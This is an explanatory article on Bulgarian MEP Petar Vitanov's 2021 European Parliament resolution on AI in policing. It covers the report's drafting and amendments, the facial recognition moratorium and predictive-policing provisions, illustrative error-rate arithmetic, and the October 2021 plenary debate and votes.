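# Petar Vitanov on AI in policing, biometric surveillance and the EU AI Act

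## Who Petar Vitanov is and how he came to write the report

Petar Vitanov is a Bulgarian politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024 with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group. In AI policy he is best known for Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on artificial intelligence in criminal law and policing. He was its rapporteur, the member who steers a report through committee and plenary. Members adopted it by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). He later followed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, for his group and argued for a ban on biometric surveillance.

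Before joining the European Parliament, Vitanov sat in Bulgaria's parliament as a member of the Bulgarian Socialist Party from April 2017 to June 2019 and worked on foreign policy and defence, according to the National Assembly of the Republic of Bulgaria's archive page *Petar Boykov Vitanov*. In the European Parliament he led the delegation of Bulgarian Socialists. The party expelled him in 2023, after he called for its leader to resign, and took him back in 2024. He stayed in the S&D group throughout and did not stand in the 2024 European election. In 2026 he campaigned for Progressive Bulgaria, the coalition led by Rumen Radev, and won a seat in the National Assembly, where he now chairs the coalition's group. He appears to have made no public statement on AI since leaving Brussels.

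Only one of his own five reports in Brussels was about AI, according to *5 Reports of Petar VITANOV* on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records in searchable form. Three concern transport: infrastructure for alternative fuels, driving bans that apply across the Union, and safety rules for the Channel Tunnel. He wrote the other two, on AI and on returning irregular migrants to Belarus, for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).

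CERRE's *Petar Vitanov*, from a Brussels think tank, and Green Transition's *Petar Vitanov*, from a Bulgarian website, both list him as a substitute member of LIBE. The AI report was in keeping with his other work for LIBE, though some accounts of his career mention only the environment and transport committees. He was working for LIBE by May 2020 at the latest, the date of his Belarus report. He was also a frequent shadow rapporteur, a member who follows another member's report on behalf of a political group. Of the 18 files in Parltrack's *18 Shadow reports of Petar VITANOV*, 13 belonged wholly or partly to LIBE. Several dealt with police data, including Europol's exchanges with New Zealand and the sharing of information between national police forces.

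### How an own-initiative report comes about

EU laws normally begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. An own-initiative report instead begins with a committee, which picks a subject and sets out what it thinks the Commission and the member states should do.

The committee's coordinators, who speak for the political groups, start the process by asking the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders sit, for permission. They allot the report to one of the groups, which supplies the rapporteur, and the other groups appoint shadows. In an ordinary case from February 2020, the coordinators of the constitutional affairs committee agreed to seek permission for a report on Parliament's right of initiative and gave it to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), according to the minutes (European Parliament, 2020).

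The rapporteur then writes a draft. Committee members propose amendments, and other committees can send opinions. Because many amendments overlap or conflict, the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs try to merge them into compromise amendments. The committee votes on the result, and then the plenary votes.

The resolution is not legally binding. The Commission sends a written response, which Parltrack lists for this file as SP(2021)791, but it does not have to do what Parliament wants. The resolution's value is political, because it records a majority position that members can cite when a binding law on the same subject comes up. In this case, the Commission proposed such a law, the AI Act, in April 2021, before LIBE had finished its report.

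### The hearing of February 2020

LIBE held a hearing on the subject on 20 February 2020, one day after the Commission published a White Paper on AI. Wahl (2020) reported in *EP LIBE*, an article for the criminal-law journal eucrim, that the discussion centred on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing. Panellists said AI was already commonly used to process voices. They were more worried about its use on faces, because of the risk to fundamental rights and the quality of the data.

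The worry was about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Facial recognition software finds each face in a camera image, turns it into a set of numbers and measures how close those numbers are to every entry on a list. If one is close enough, the system reports a match. Police can do this live, so that an officer gets an alert while the person is still in view. They can also do it on stored recordings, days or months later, to work out who attended a demonstration or whom a suspect met.

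Verification is a different task, although it may use much the same software. At an automatic passport gate, a traveller looks into a camera and the machine compares their face with the photograph in their passport. The traveller knows about the check, and nobody else's face is processed. A camera that searches a crowd for a wanted person has to process everyone in the crowd.

The size of the crowd also makes small error rates matter. Suppose a system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. In a station that 100,000 people use each day, that makes about 100 false alerts a day, and if the police are looking for three people, nearly every alert points to someone innocent. (The figures are only an illustration. Real rates depend on the system, the cameras and the threshold for a match.)

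Jan Kleijssen spoke at the hearing for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Kleijssen (2020), in *LIBE Public Hearing*, pointed out that authorities can use facial recognition without people's knowledge because it needs no physical contact, and that it has "proven error rates". Kleijssen argued that police should therefore have to justify why they absolutely need it. Kleijssen also gave examples of how AI can help police, such as finding new clues in cold cases and better tracing images of child abuse, and did not oppose police use of AI as such.

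Predictive policing, the hearing's other main subject, is software that forecasts crime. One kind uses the times and locations of past offences to mark the areas where the next ones are most likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. Kleijssen's example was PredPol, an American product. After almost ten years of use, critics found that it told officers nothing they did not already know. Another problem is that patrols find more offences where they go more often, those offences enter the records, and the next forecast sends the patrols back. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, a summary of the committee's report, includes such feedback loops among the risks.

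The other kind scores individuals on how likely they are to offend or reoffend, based on how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past. Kleijssen named HART in Britain and COMPAS in the United States, which assess the risk that someone will reoffend. He objected that such tools attribute the characteristics of a statistical group to an individual, whereas many countries require courts to fit a sentence to the individual. This objection would hold even if the tools' statistics were sound.

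A LIBE delegation also visited the United States that February. The European Parliament (2021) cites both the hearing and the report of that visit in the preamble to its resolution.

### A draft by Tudor Ciuhodaru

Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian doctor who, like Vitanov, belonged to the S&D group, wrote the first draft of the report, which committee members discussed in the early summer of 2020. Wahl's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* shows that the draft already contained much of the later resolution. Ciuhodaru wanted police and courts to use only AI whose workings people could explain and trace. Authorities would have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, and would have to undergo audits. An accountable person would always make the decision. Ciuhodaru also called for a moratorium on facial recognition systems for law enforcement.

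Two other committees prepared opinions. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/European Free Alliance group, wrote the one for the Internal Market Committee, which adopted it on 3 September 2020 by 40 votes to 4. All twelve EPP members who took part voted in favour. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) of that meeting still list Ciuhodaru as LIBE's rapporteur. Vitanov was rapporteur by the time LIBE voted at the end of June 2021.

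The handover therefore happened during those ten months, most likely because Ciuhodaru had left the committee. According to Wikipedia's *Tudor Ciuhodaru*, he belonged to LIBE only from 2019 to 2020. If that is right, the S&D group needed another committee member to finish the report it had been allotted, and Vitanov already knew the draft well because he had tabled amendments to it.

### The eighteen amendments

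Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists those amendments, 18 in all. All 18 also appear, with the same numbers and wording, in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Tudor CIUHODARU related to 2020/2016(INI)*. The two men evidently tabled them together, so they are not Vitanov's personal programme. Parltrack dates LIBE's amendments to the draft to 20 July 2020, before the handover. Ciuhodaru, then the S&D rapporteur, was probably improving the draft with help from Vitanov, who later inherited it.

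Half of the 18 concern recitals, the opening clauses of a resolution, which give its reasons and make no demands. Some of these give only background, such as a definition of AI and the remark that no program could yet, in 2020, match human flexibility across wider domains. Others deal with responsibility. The two members argued that so many people and components contribute to a police AI system that it becomes hard to say who is to blame when it goes wrong, and that member states must in the end guarantee respect for fundamental rights.

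In another recital, Vitanov and Ciuhodaru wanted the European Parliament to state that AI systems must serve humans and be designed so that "they can always be shut down by a human operator". Parliament kept the idea as a recital in the final resolution, so it expresses a principle without requesting action from any authority.

The amendment on auditable algorithms had more practical effect. It allowed police forces in the EU to buy only tools whose algorithms and logic they could inspect, evaluate and vet themselves, so vendors could no longer close off a product by calling it proprietary. The reasoning connects with another of the 18, on the excessive trust people place in seemingly scientific results, because an officer who can't find out how a system reached its recommendation is badly placed to overrule it. The proposal guaranteed access only to the police. Kolaja's draft opinion went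 further and proposed that police tools be open-source software. Parliament settled between the two, keeping the purchasing rule and extending access to the judiciary and independent auditors.

The compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment also survived, though Vitanov can hardly take credit for it, because Ciuhodaru had put it in the original draft. The joint amendment seems to have added the point that authorities could often build on the data protection impact assessments they already had to carry out. Parliament later made the demand stricter. According to the summary on Parltrack, civil society should take an active part in the assessments, and authorities should publish them, as far as possible, before they deploy a system.

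On biometrics the two members were surprisingly mild. They wrote that remote identification "may pose specific risks to fundamental rights" and that the implications could vary considerably with purpose, context and scope, but they did not ask for a ban. They also mentioned automatic border gates at airports in the same sentence as facial recognition in public places, which obscures the difference between verifying a traveller and searching a crowd. A separate amendment tied biometric data to human dignity, the basis of all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it did not include a ban either.

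The ban on biometric mass surveillance, for which the resolution became known, therefore came from elsewhere. Parltrack lists 348 amendments to the file from all the committees. One of them, to the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, calls on the Commission to ban any biometric processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces, if necessary by taking legal action against member states through infringement proceedings. Parliament adopted almost the same demand in October 2021. Vitanov's part as rapporteur was to get similar language through the negotiations and defend it afterwards.

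The groups' negotiators had a final set of compromise amendments in June 2021. The amendments cite the Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (European Parliament, 2021). One of the speakers had come to present the charter at the hearing sixteen months earlier, and Ciuhodaru had asked to add it. LIBE adopted the report on 29 June by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to *European Parliament’s LIBE Committee adopted a New Draft Report on the Use*. The Internal Market Committee had approved Kolaja's opinion by a much wider margin the previous September.

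## What the 2021 resolution asks for and the facts it rests on

The European Parliament's resolution has 36 numbered paragraphs, and their demands vary considerably in strength. News reports tended to merge them into a single ban. Schneier (2021), in *The European Parliament Voted to Ban Remote Biometric Surveillance*, passed on a report that members wanted a permanent ban on automatically recognising individuals in public. Members did ask for such a ban, but only on recognition by features other than the face, such as gait and voice. For police identification by face, they asked for a moratorium until certain conditions are met. The European Parliament's own summary distinguishes between the two demands.

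| Paragraph | Subject | What Parliament asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | AI that proposes judicial decisions | Ban |
| 24 | Police use of AI to predict which individuals or groups will offend | "Opposes" it |
| 26 | Automated recognition of gait, voice and other features apart from the face, in public places | Permanent prohibition |
| 27 | Police use of facial recognition to identify people | Moratorium, except to identify victims of crime |
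| 28 | Police use of private face databases such as Clearview AI | Ban |
| 31 | Biometric processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public places | Ban |
| 32 | Mass scoring of citizens | Support for a ban |

The moratorium would end only when four conditions hold:

- The technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights.
- The results are free of bias and discrimination.
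- The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, with strict democratic control and oversight.
- There is empirical evidence that using the technology is necessary and proportionate.

In Ciuhodaru's draft, the last condition was public trust, and Sophia in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal, proposed asking for evidence instead, as Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2020/2016(INI)* shows. The change made the condition stricter, because a good publicity campaign might win trust, while evidence requires someone to run a test. But Parliament didn't say who would judge whether the conditions are met, and it set no review date, so the moratorium could easily last for decades.

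In 't Veld's amendments are also close to the final wording on prediction and on Clearview AI, an American company whose database then held more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites. Some of the toughest lines in Vitanov's report therefore probably came from a member of another political group. Besides the ban on private face databases, Parliament wanted member states to require police to disclose whether they used Clearview. A case in New York shows why disclosure is needed. *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) says reporters found in 2020 that more than 40 members of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) had opened free trial accounts and run over 11,000 searches. The department issued clearer guidance only afterwards.

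The paragraph on prediction is narrower than headlines such as The Next Web's *EU Parliament calls for ban on predictive policing* (2021) imply. Parliament opposes making predictions about individuals or groups to identify people likely to commit a crime. A map that marks a street as risky without singling anyone out seems to fall outside this. In the same paragraph, Parliament warns that predictive policing cannot be the "sole basis for an intervention", which would be pointless if it opposed every use. The word "AI" leaves another gap, because Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* describes most of the systems it covers as classic statistics, and a police force could argue that Parliament's objection doesn't apply to them.

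The ban on AI in court covers even software that only proposes a decision, and it applies even if a judge signs that decision. Parliament did not object to tools that help courts search and manage their case files.

### Safeguards for the uses that remain

For example, the purchasing rule would require a vendor selling police software to sort seized financial records to open the product to inspection. Parliament also recommended open-source software where possible and wanted binding rules requiring authorities to publish their contracts with vendors.

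The compulsory impact assessment would come next and would have to specify safeguards against any risks it identified. Once the software was running, an independent authority would periodically audit any system that could significantly affect people's lives, checking its accuracy and looking for harmful effects. The results would go into public registers, where citizens could see which systems the police used and what the authorities had done about any violation of rights.

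Finally, as in Ciuhodaru's draft, an accountable human would have to take every decision with legal effect. This is the easiest safeguard to satisfy on paper, because an officer can approve whatever the machine recommends. To counter such excessive trust, Parliament proposed training officers to question recommendations and override them when necessary.

Parliament wanted it always to be possible to reduce a system's computations to a form that humans can comprehend, a requirement that may be impossible to meet. Modern facial recognition relies on neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and no one can reduce those to a readable chain of reasons. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude most facial recognition software, even for uses that Parliament accepts. Parliament probably meant something looser, such as documentation of the training data and of how the system performs.

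### Do the paragraphs on faces fit together?

In paragraph 25, Parliament wants police to limit facial recognition to "clearly warranted purposes", which assumes that they may use it. In paragraph 27, it wants them to stop using it to identify people for now. In paragraph 30, it classes biometric identification by police as always "high risk" and subject to extra requirements, which is how legislators usually treat something legal. In paragraph 31, it calls for a ban.

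On one reading, all of this is consistent. Checking a traveller's face against a passport may continue if the authorities can mitigate the harm. Police stop identifying people by their faces until the four conditions hold. If they resume, they may do so only for warranted purposes and under the rules for high-risk systems, and never in a way that leads to mass surveillance.

Parliament did not define mass surveillance, so the scope of the ban is unclear. If processing every face in a crowd to find one suspect counts, live facial recognition in public is banned permanently, and the moratorium matters mainly for searches of stored pictures, such as comparing a photograph of a burglar with a police database. If mass surveillance begins only when police track people in bulk, cameras with a list of wanted persons could return one day. Patrick Breyer, a German member who campaigned for the ban,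 took the broad view. In *Historic moment*, he gives facial recognition in public spaces as an example of mass surveillance. The wording slightly supports his reading, because elsewhere Parliament calls for a ban on applications that "could result in" mass surveillance.

Parliament demanded infringement proceedings, which the Commission can bring only against a state that is breaking EU law. Parliament evidently thought that some of this surveillance was already illegal. It also said in the preamble that many tools used outside the EU would break the Union's data protection rules.

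According to a press release reprinted by European Business Review, members wanted to discontinue automated border gates. The resolution does not call for this and includes only the joint amendment's mild wording about specific risks.

Oddly, under the resolution, police might one day be allowed to identify people in public by their faces, while identifying them by their walk would be permanently banned. Parliament gave no reason for treating facial recognition more leniently.

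### What American police told the visitors

Parliament based much of its case against predictive policing on LIBE's mission to the United States in February 2020. It recalled that the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told members that they had phased out their predictive programmes because of a lack of effectiveness, discriminatory impact and practical failure. Both had turned to community policing, in which officers work with residents on local problems, and Parliament stated that this had led to a decline in crime.

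New York did have a programme to phase out. The Brennan Center (2021), a law and policy institute in New York, dates the NYPD's first predictive algorithms to 2013. Before that, commanders used maps of crime "hot spots", some of them drawn by hand. In 2016 the department tested and compared software from the companies PredPol, Azavea and Keystats, according to documents the Brennan Center obtained after two years of litigation. The department chose none of them and developed its own.

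In 2015 the department's commissioner called predictive policing "the wave of the future", The Intercept (2018) reported. In a document quoted by Security Magazine, the department claimed that its custom-built algorithms predicted crime better than ordinary hot-spot analysis. That is hard to reconcile with what the visitors heard, but the two statements could both be true, because a more accurate forecast does not necessarily help patrols prevent crime.

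It is harder to establish whether New York really stopped, but the department's recent publications are consistent with the claim. NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026) describes the tools as capable only of searching records. NYPD's *Domain Awareness System* (2026), the policy for its main data platform, does not list forecasting among the platform's capabilities. New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) counts only three algorithmic tools at the police department.

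However, these descriptions come from the department itself, and they have gaps. The NYPD withheld the names of some data analysis tools, saying that disclosure would interfere with investigations. Drafts of both policies also said that the systems used no AI or machine learning, but the department removed that statement after members of the public pointed out that the terms have no standard definition. Chohlas-Wood, the department's former director of analytics, complains that the city's inventory omits tools that most people would call AI. The NYPD probably did end or shrink its forecasting, but no public document seems to give a date or a reason.

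Even less can be checked about Cambridge, because Parliament named no product and gave no dates or figures. It also did not say which officers had spoken to the delegation. According to Agence Europe, seven members travelled to Washington and Boston from 26 to 28 February. Cambridge is across the river from Boston, but New York was not one of the stops, so it is unclear how members got the NYPD's account.

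This testimony carries some weight because police officers have little reason to invent the failure of a tool their own force paid for. They are credible when they say they lost faith in it, but their word alone can't show that the tool failed, much less that its replacement lowered crime. Showing an effect on crime would require comparing places that switched to community policing with similar places that didn't.

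Crime often moves in the same direction across a whole country, whatever one police force does. Chohlas-Wood notes that rates for many offences were falling both in New York and nationally in 2025 and early 2026. Hot-spot policing is another possible explanation for falling crime. According to the Community Resource Hub, researchers found that sending extra police to hot spots, in cities such as New York, reduced crime without necessarily pushing it elsewhere. This is awkward for Parliament because predictive policing developed directly from hot-spot policing. Parliament should have left out its sentence on falling crime, since its objection to predicting individual behaviour did not depend on it.

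### How old records shape new predictions

Police records show only the offences that someone noticed and wrote down, which is what drives the feedback loop between patrols and forecasts. Take two districts with the same amount of drug dealing. Last year police sent 60 of their 100 patrols to the first and 40 to the second, and each patrol recorded one offence. The records now show 60 offences against 40. Software that distributes patrols in proportion to past offences will send 60 and 40 again, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. If commanders instead send 80 patrols to whichever district ranks first, next year's records will show 80 against 20. The gap has grown, although nobody in either district has changed their behaviour. (The numbers are invented.)

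The strength of this loop depends on the kind of record. Police usually learn about gunshot victims regardless of where they patrol. In a records request, the Brennan Center (2018) noted that the NYPD's forecasts used events from the previous three years, such as emergency calls about shots fired and a database of shootings. Those records depend mostly on victims and callers, so the loop should be fairly weak. It is much stronger for drug possession and other offences that police find by stopping people. The Intercept lists arrest records and "stop and frisk" encounters among the usual inputs of crime-forecasting software.

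LIBE heard about this before it wrote its report. Andrea Nill Sánchez, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the February 2020 hearing that predictive systems would never be safe until the criminal justice system behind them was reformed, according to The Next Web's *AI Now* (2020). The institute had examined American police forces with a record of unlawful or corrupt practices, and Techdirt's *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data* describes two of its cases. In Chicago, tainted data went directly into the city's predictive system. In New Orleans, the institute inferred an extremely high risk from the force's history. Both cases concern the data used to make forecasts. To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would also have to show that forecasts changed where officers went and that the new records then widened the gap.

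### Whom the software mistakes for someone else

When Vitanov presented the report in plenary, he relied on the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), he said the ACLU had demonstrated to the US Congress in May 2019 that facial recognition makes more errors with people of colour. He added that the organisation had called the technology unregulated, dangerous, racially biased and often untested. The ACLU campaigns against police use of facial recognition, so its testimony is weaker evidence than measurements by a neutral body would be.

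The resolution goes further than Vitanov did. Parliament said that many identification technologies disproportionately misidentify racialised people, some ethnic communities, LGBTI people, children, the elderly and women. Williams and Kind (2019) had used very similar wording about Black people and other ethnic minorities in *Report explores potential harms of increased use of data-driven technologies*, a report for the European Network Against Racism. Parliament extended the claim to several more groups without giving a figure for any of them.

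The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests facial recognition, published a large study in December 2019. When the software compared one face with one photograph, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of a whole database, which are closer to police work, African American women had higher rates of false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any such difference. Parliament was right about many products of the time, but the size of the disparity depended heavily on which product a police force bought. The 2019 figures are not a reliable guide to software on sale in 2026.

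Police don't always look at such tests. City & State (2023) reported that an audit found no evidence that the NYPD had reviewed NIST's evaluation or decided what level of accuracy it would accept. Police would at least have to find out their false positive and false negative rates in order to publish them, as Parliament asked.

### False alerts in a crowd

Parliament made the point about large crowds and small error rates in its preamble. Return to the station with 100,000 passers-by, and suppose that 10 of them are wanted. A system that recognises 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are right. (These figures and those in the next two paragraphs are illustrative.)

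Even if a better product cut the false alerts to a tenth, there would be 10 of them and 9 correct ones, so more than half of the alerts would still point to the wrong person. Police can also require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but it will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 people belong to a minority, and the system wrongly flags 0.3% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. That makes 60 false alerts for the minority and 40 for the rest. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the minority gets 60% of the false alerts despite being 20% of the crowd.

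A month-long trial of weapons scanners in the New York subway also produced many more false alerts than weapons. Chohlas-Wood reports that police had 118 false hits and recovered 12 knives and no guns. With face recognition, how much a false alert matters depends on what officers do next. If an officer compares the two pictures and sees the mistake, the passer-by may never notice. If officers stop and search everyone the system flags, they will search about a hundred innocent people along with the nine it flagged correctly.

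### If the software made no mistakes

Flawless facial recognition would remove the false alerts and the unequal error rates, which would largely meet the first two conditions for ending the moratorium. The other two would still have to be met, because accuracy does not affect whether the law prevents misuse or whether police need to scan a whole station to find ten people.

Parliament also asserted a right "not to be identified at all", unless the law requires identification for compelling and legitimate public interests. A perfectly accurate system would threaten that right more than a faulty one, since no one could expect it to miss them. It would also give more reason for Vitanov's fear that people would stay away from demonstrations. Greater accuracy would not change Parliament's view that Clearview's pictures were collected illegally.

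An error rate of zero is hard to define for predictive policing. Software could forecast next year's police records perfectly and still be wrong about crime, because the records partly reflect where officers looked. Parliament's objection of principle applies even when a forecast about a person is correct. Parliament said that modern criminal law rests on the idea that authorities react to an offence after someone has committed it. A person whom the software correctly rates as likely to offend has not yet committed the offence.

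## The 2021 debate, the votes and the reactions

Parliament debated Vitanov's report on the evening of 4 October 2021 and voted the next day. Members disagreed over whether some police uses of AI are so harmful that no safeguard is enough. Vitanov thought so and wanted "clear red lines", though he also said that the technology "holds great promise". Most of his opponents accepted that it needed safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed police use of AI as such.

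His opening speech, in the European Parliament's verbatim report, makes four main arguments, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Flawed whoever uses it

Vitanov said it was certain that AI systems can discriminate, citing data from campaign groups, LIBE's visit to Washington and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He spoke of people who had lost social security benefits because of faulty software and others arrested because of flawed facial recognition, but he named no cases. His remark that the victims are "always" the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans can't be literally true. He argued that a flawed technology is "flawed no matter who uses it", so democracies are no exception.

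One reply is that engineers can fix the technology's flaws. Ylva Johansson, then the European Commissioner for Home Affairs, said that accuracy had risen significantly in recent years and that experts must confirm each potential match before police act. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe, wanted to invest in the technology until it was good enough, and thought it could reduce discrimination in policing. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), asked for honest comparisons between algorithms and people, so that Parliament could choose whichever decides better.

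Jurzyca's test is a good one, and Vitanov did not address it. Software sometimes picks the wrong person from a database, but so do eyewitnesses at identity parades. Jurzyca cited New Jersey, where he said AI had helped make pretrial detention decisions fairer and more efficient. The same reform also largely ended money bail, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. Jurzyca also exaggerated what the report proposed. He said it would ban AI wherever it might have legal effects on an individual, but for most such uses Parliament only required a human to take the decision.

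Johansson's assurance about experts is weaker than it sounds. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had asked members to imagine police bursting into their homes because software had flagged them. Johansson answered that AI is not allowed to decide to break into a home or arrest anyone. Her answer establishes who is formally responsible, but Vitanov and Ciuhodaru had warned in 2020 that officers may trust the software too much to overrule it.

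Two members doubted that the software was biased. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian ECR member who had written the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, congratulated Vitanov and then asked whether anyone thought AI was a racist or a misogynist. But software can misidentify some groups more often than others without holding any opinions. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, suggested that the racist bias in examples from abroad did not lie in the algorithms. He may have been right about where the bias started, but it can enter the software through police records.

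Even so, an argument from flaws can justify a moratorium on facial recognition but not a permanent ban.

### Anonymity in a crowd

Vitanov's argument about public places would hold even if the technology had no flaws. People at a demonstration are visible but mostly anonymous, because no officer can recognise thousands of strangers. If a camera could recognise everyone, he said, the group would lose that anonymity, and some people might stop joining strikes or peaceful demonstrations. This could happen even if the police never ran a search, as long as people believed they might.

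He gave no evidence of how many people would stay away. Kolaja gave the more concrete example of journalists, who he said could not work safely under mass surveillance. He feared that oligarchs already undermining the rule of law would use facial recognition to persecute them.

Johansson replied that the Commission, too, saw no room for mass surveillance. Its proposed AI Act already prohibited live biometric identification by police in public places, with a few narrow exceptions. Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian EPP member, said the law should allow some uses: looking for a missing child, preventing a specific and imminent terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of serious crimes. The missing child is probably the hardest case for Vitanov, because few people would want police to search without using a system that works.

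But passers-by can't tell whom the system is looking for when it processes their faces. Police would also have to install the equipment beforehand and could then use it for other searches. Cornelia Ernst, a German member of The Left, feared that face matching would gradually become a standard police method. Johansson's prohibition also covered only live recognition, so it would do little to reassure demonstrators worried that police would search the recordings a week later.

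### Punishment before the act

Vitanov objected that profiling can bring serious consequences for people "before they have carried out the alleged action". Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, says he drew on its report *Automating Injustice*. He also said that the purpose of such systems is to undermine the presumption of innocence. That is unfair to the people who build them, who generally want to prevent crime, although the systems may well undermine that presumption.

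One can reply that the presumption of innocence has never stopped police from watching a suspect. Johansson pointed out that EU law already guaranteed this presumption, along with the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, listed forecasting criminal activity as one of the benefits of AI. Jurzyca's comparison with human decisions is also harder for Vitanov to answer here than it was on errors. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial has to guess whether that person will flee or offend again, with or without software, so an objection to acting on predictions would apply to the judge too.

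Miroslav Radačovský, a non-attached Slovak member who had been a judge for many years, said that decisions on guilt and punishment have to be individual, as Kleijssen had said at the hearing. A judge can also question the accused and give reasons that the defence can contest. This is an advantage, though it doesn't mean that the judge predicts more accurately.

Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, went further than Vitanov. She said that getting the technology "good enough" was not the only issue, and she compared profiling systems to nuclear bombs. The official record quotes her as calling the systems "weapons of mass destruction", but Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported the phrase as "Math Destruction", a pun that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil had used as a book title.

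Vitanov returned to profiling in his closing speech. He described a single mother who works 12 hours a day and can't afford to leave a poor neighbourhood, and challenged his opponents to convince her that her children were potential criminals. The example works well because the children have done nothing and did not choose where they live. But it has little to do with facial recognition, the subject of two of the three amendments he was asking members to defeat.

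### Rights before security

Vitanov ended his opening speech by saying he was confident that members would place fundamental rights before technological progress, "and even before security", because, he said, there is no security without freedom. Johansson began with the murder of Peter R. de Vries, a Dutch journalist shot that summer, and called it an attack on the right to life and the freedom of the media. Maite Pagazaurtundúa, a Spanish liberal, said that letting sophisticated criminals go unpunished would damage victims' right to justice.

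This is a good reply to Vitanov's slogan, because it shows that there are rights on both sides. But if Parliament has to weigh them against each other, it matters how much a particular technology helps the police. The main successes that speakers cited had little to do with facial recognition in public:

| Example | Speaker | What it involved | Facial recognition in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests after the murder of de Vries | Johansson | Cameras and part of a number plate | No |
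| Child abuse investigations in a German state | Johansson | Sorting 3,000 terabytes of seized data | No |
| EncroChat, Sky ECC and Trojan Shield | Johansson | Hundreds of millions of captured phone messages | No |
| Detention before trial in New Jersey | Jurzyca | Assessing the risk posed by defendants | No |
| Paris attacks of November 2015 | Fabienne Keller (Renew) | AI and facial recognition | Keller did not say |

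In the de Vries case, police used modern camera systems to find the suspects' car and caught them within an hour. Johansson said the killers would otherwise have got away. The example gives her some support, because cameras that look for one number plate presumably have to check many other cars. But nothing in Vitanov's report would have stopped this search, and a number plate identifies a vehicle, which people don't have to take to a demonstration.

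Johansson's figures on child abuse are a strong argument for letting police use AI. An officer looking at one picture per second, eight hours a day, would have needed more than 2,000 years to get through the material. She said a computer is at least 10 to 20 times faster and works around the clock. A single computer would still take about 33 to 67 years, so the police would need many of them.

Sorting these pictures is not surveillance of a public place, but it exposes a weakness in Vitanov's moratorium that no one in the debate spelled out. The only exemption was for identifying victims, so under a literal reading police could use facial recognition to identify an abused child but not the abuser in the same picture. Zarzalejos came closest to this objection when he said that investigators have to identify victims, perpetrators and the places where the abuse happened.

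Keller gave the only concrete example of a success involving facial recognition. She said it had helped investigators identify, locate and arrest the suspected Paris attackers. She did not explain whether police had scanned people in public or searched stored pictures, so her example can't show that live recognition works. She also wanted strict limits and judicial control.

### The amendments

Some EPP members proposed changes to three paragraphs of the report. Parltrack lists votes on amendments to paragraph 24 (the objection to predicting who will offend), paragraph 27 (the moratorium on facial recognition) and paragraph 31 (the ban on biometric mass surveillance). According to Breyer, the amendment to paragraph 31 would have removed the ban.

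The speeches indicate what the EPP wanted instead. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member speaking for the group, said it was "too easy to argue for moratoria or bans" without considering what police officers face. He wanted to judge whether each use was necessary and proportionate in its context. He would allow facial recognition in public if it met that test and was also subject to limits on time and place, democratic oversight and, where necessary, prior legal authorisation. Zarzalejos said the amendments provided for prior approval by a judge. Together, the amendments would probably have replaced prohibitions with conditions.

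In an open letter to their colleagues, Breyer and Vitanov (2021), with other members, called these procedural requirements a "fig leaf" for mass surveillance. The phrase is harsh, because a judge can stop police from using a camera network in trivial cases. Still, a judge who approves the search for one suspect has no reason to suspect the thousands of other people whose faces the cameras will process. The limits on time and place would reduce their number, but most would still be innocent.

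The letter also said that the European Court of Justice had "consistently" annulled indiscriminate bulk processing of personal data. This overstated the case law, because in 2020 the court had accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security may require telecoms companies to retain everyone's traffic data for a limited time.

In his closing speech, Vitanov divided the speakers into two groups. His own group wanted to protect rights by keeping out unreliable applications, while the other wanted to set conditions for using them. He called this "a political choice". According to the official record, he then urged members "not to reject" the amendments. This was evidently a slip, since he went on to say that the amendments would significantly alter the spirit of the report.

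### How members voted

After LIBE's vote on 29 June, Paulic, in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*, expected the plenary vote in September, but it took place on 5 October. Members rejected the EPP amendments earlier that day, and Mangin's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* went to press before the result of the final vote was known. Parliament announced the result on 6 October, which is why some accounts give that as the date of the vote.

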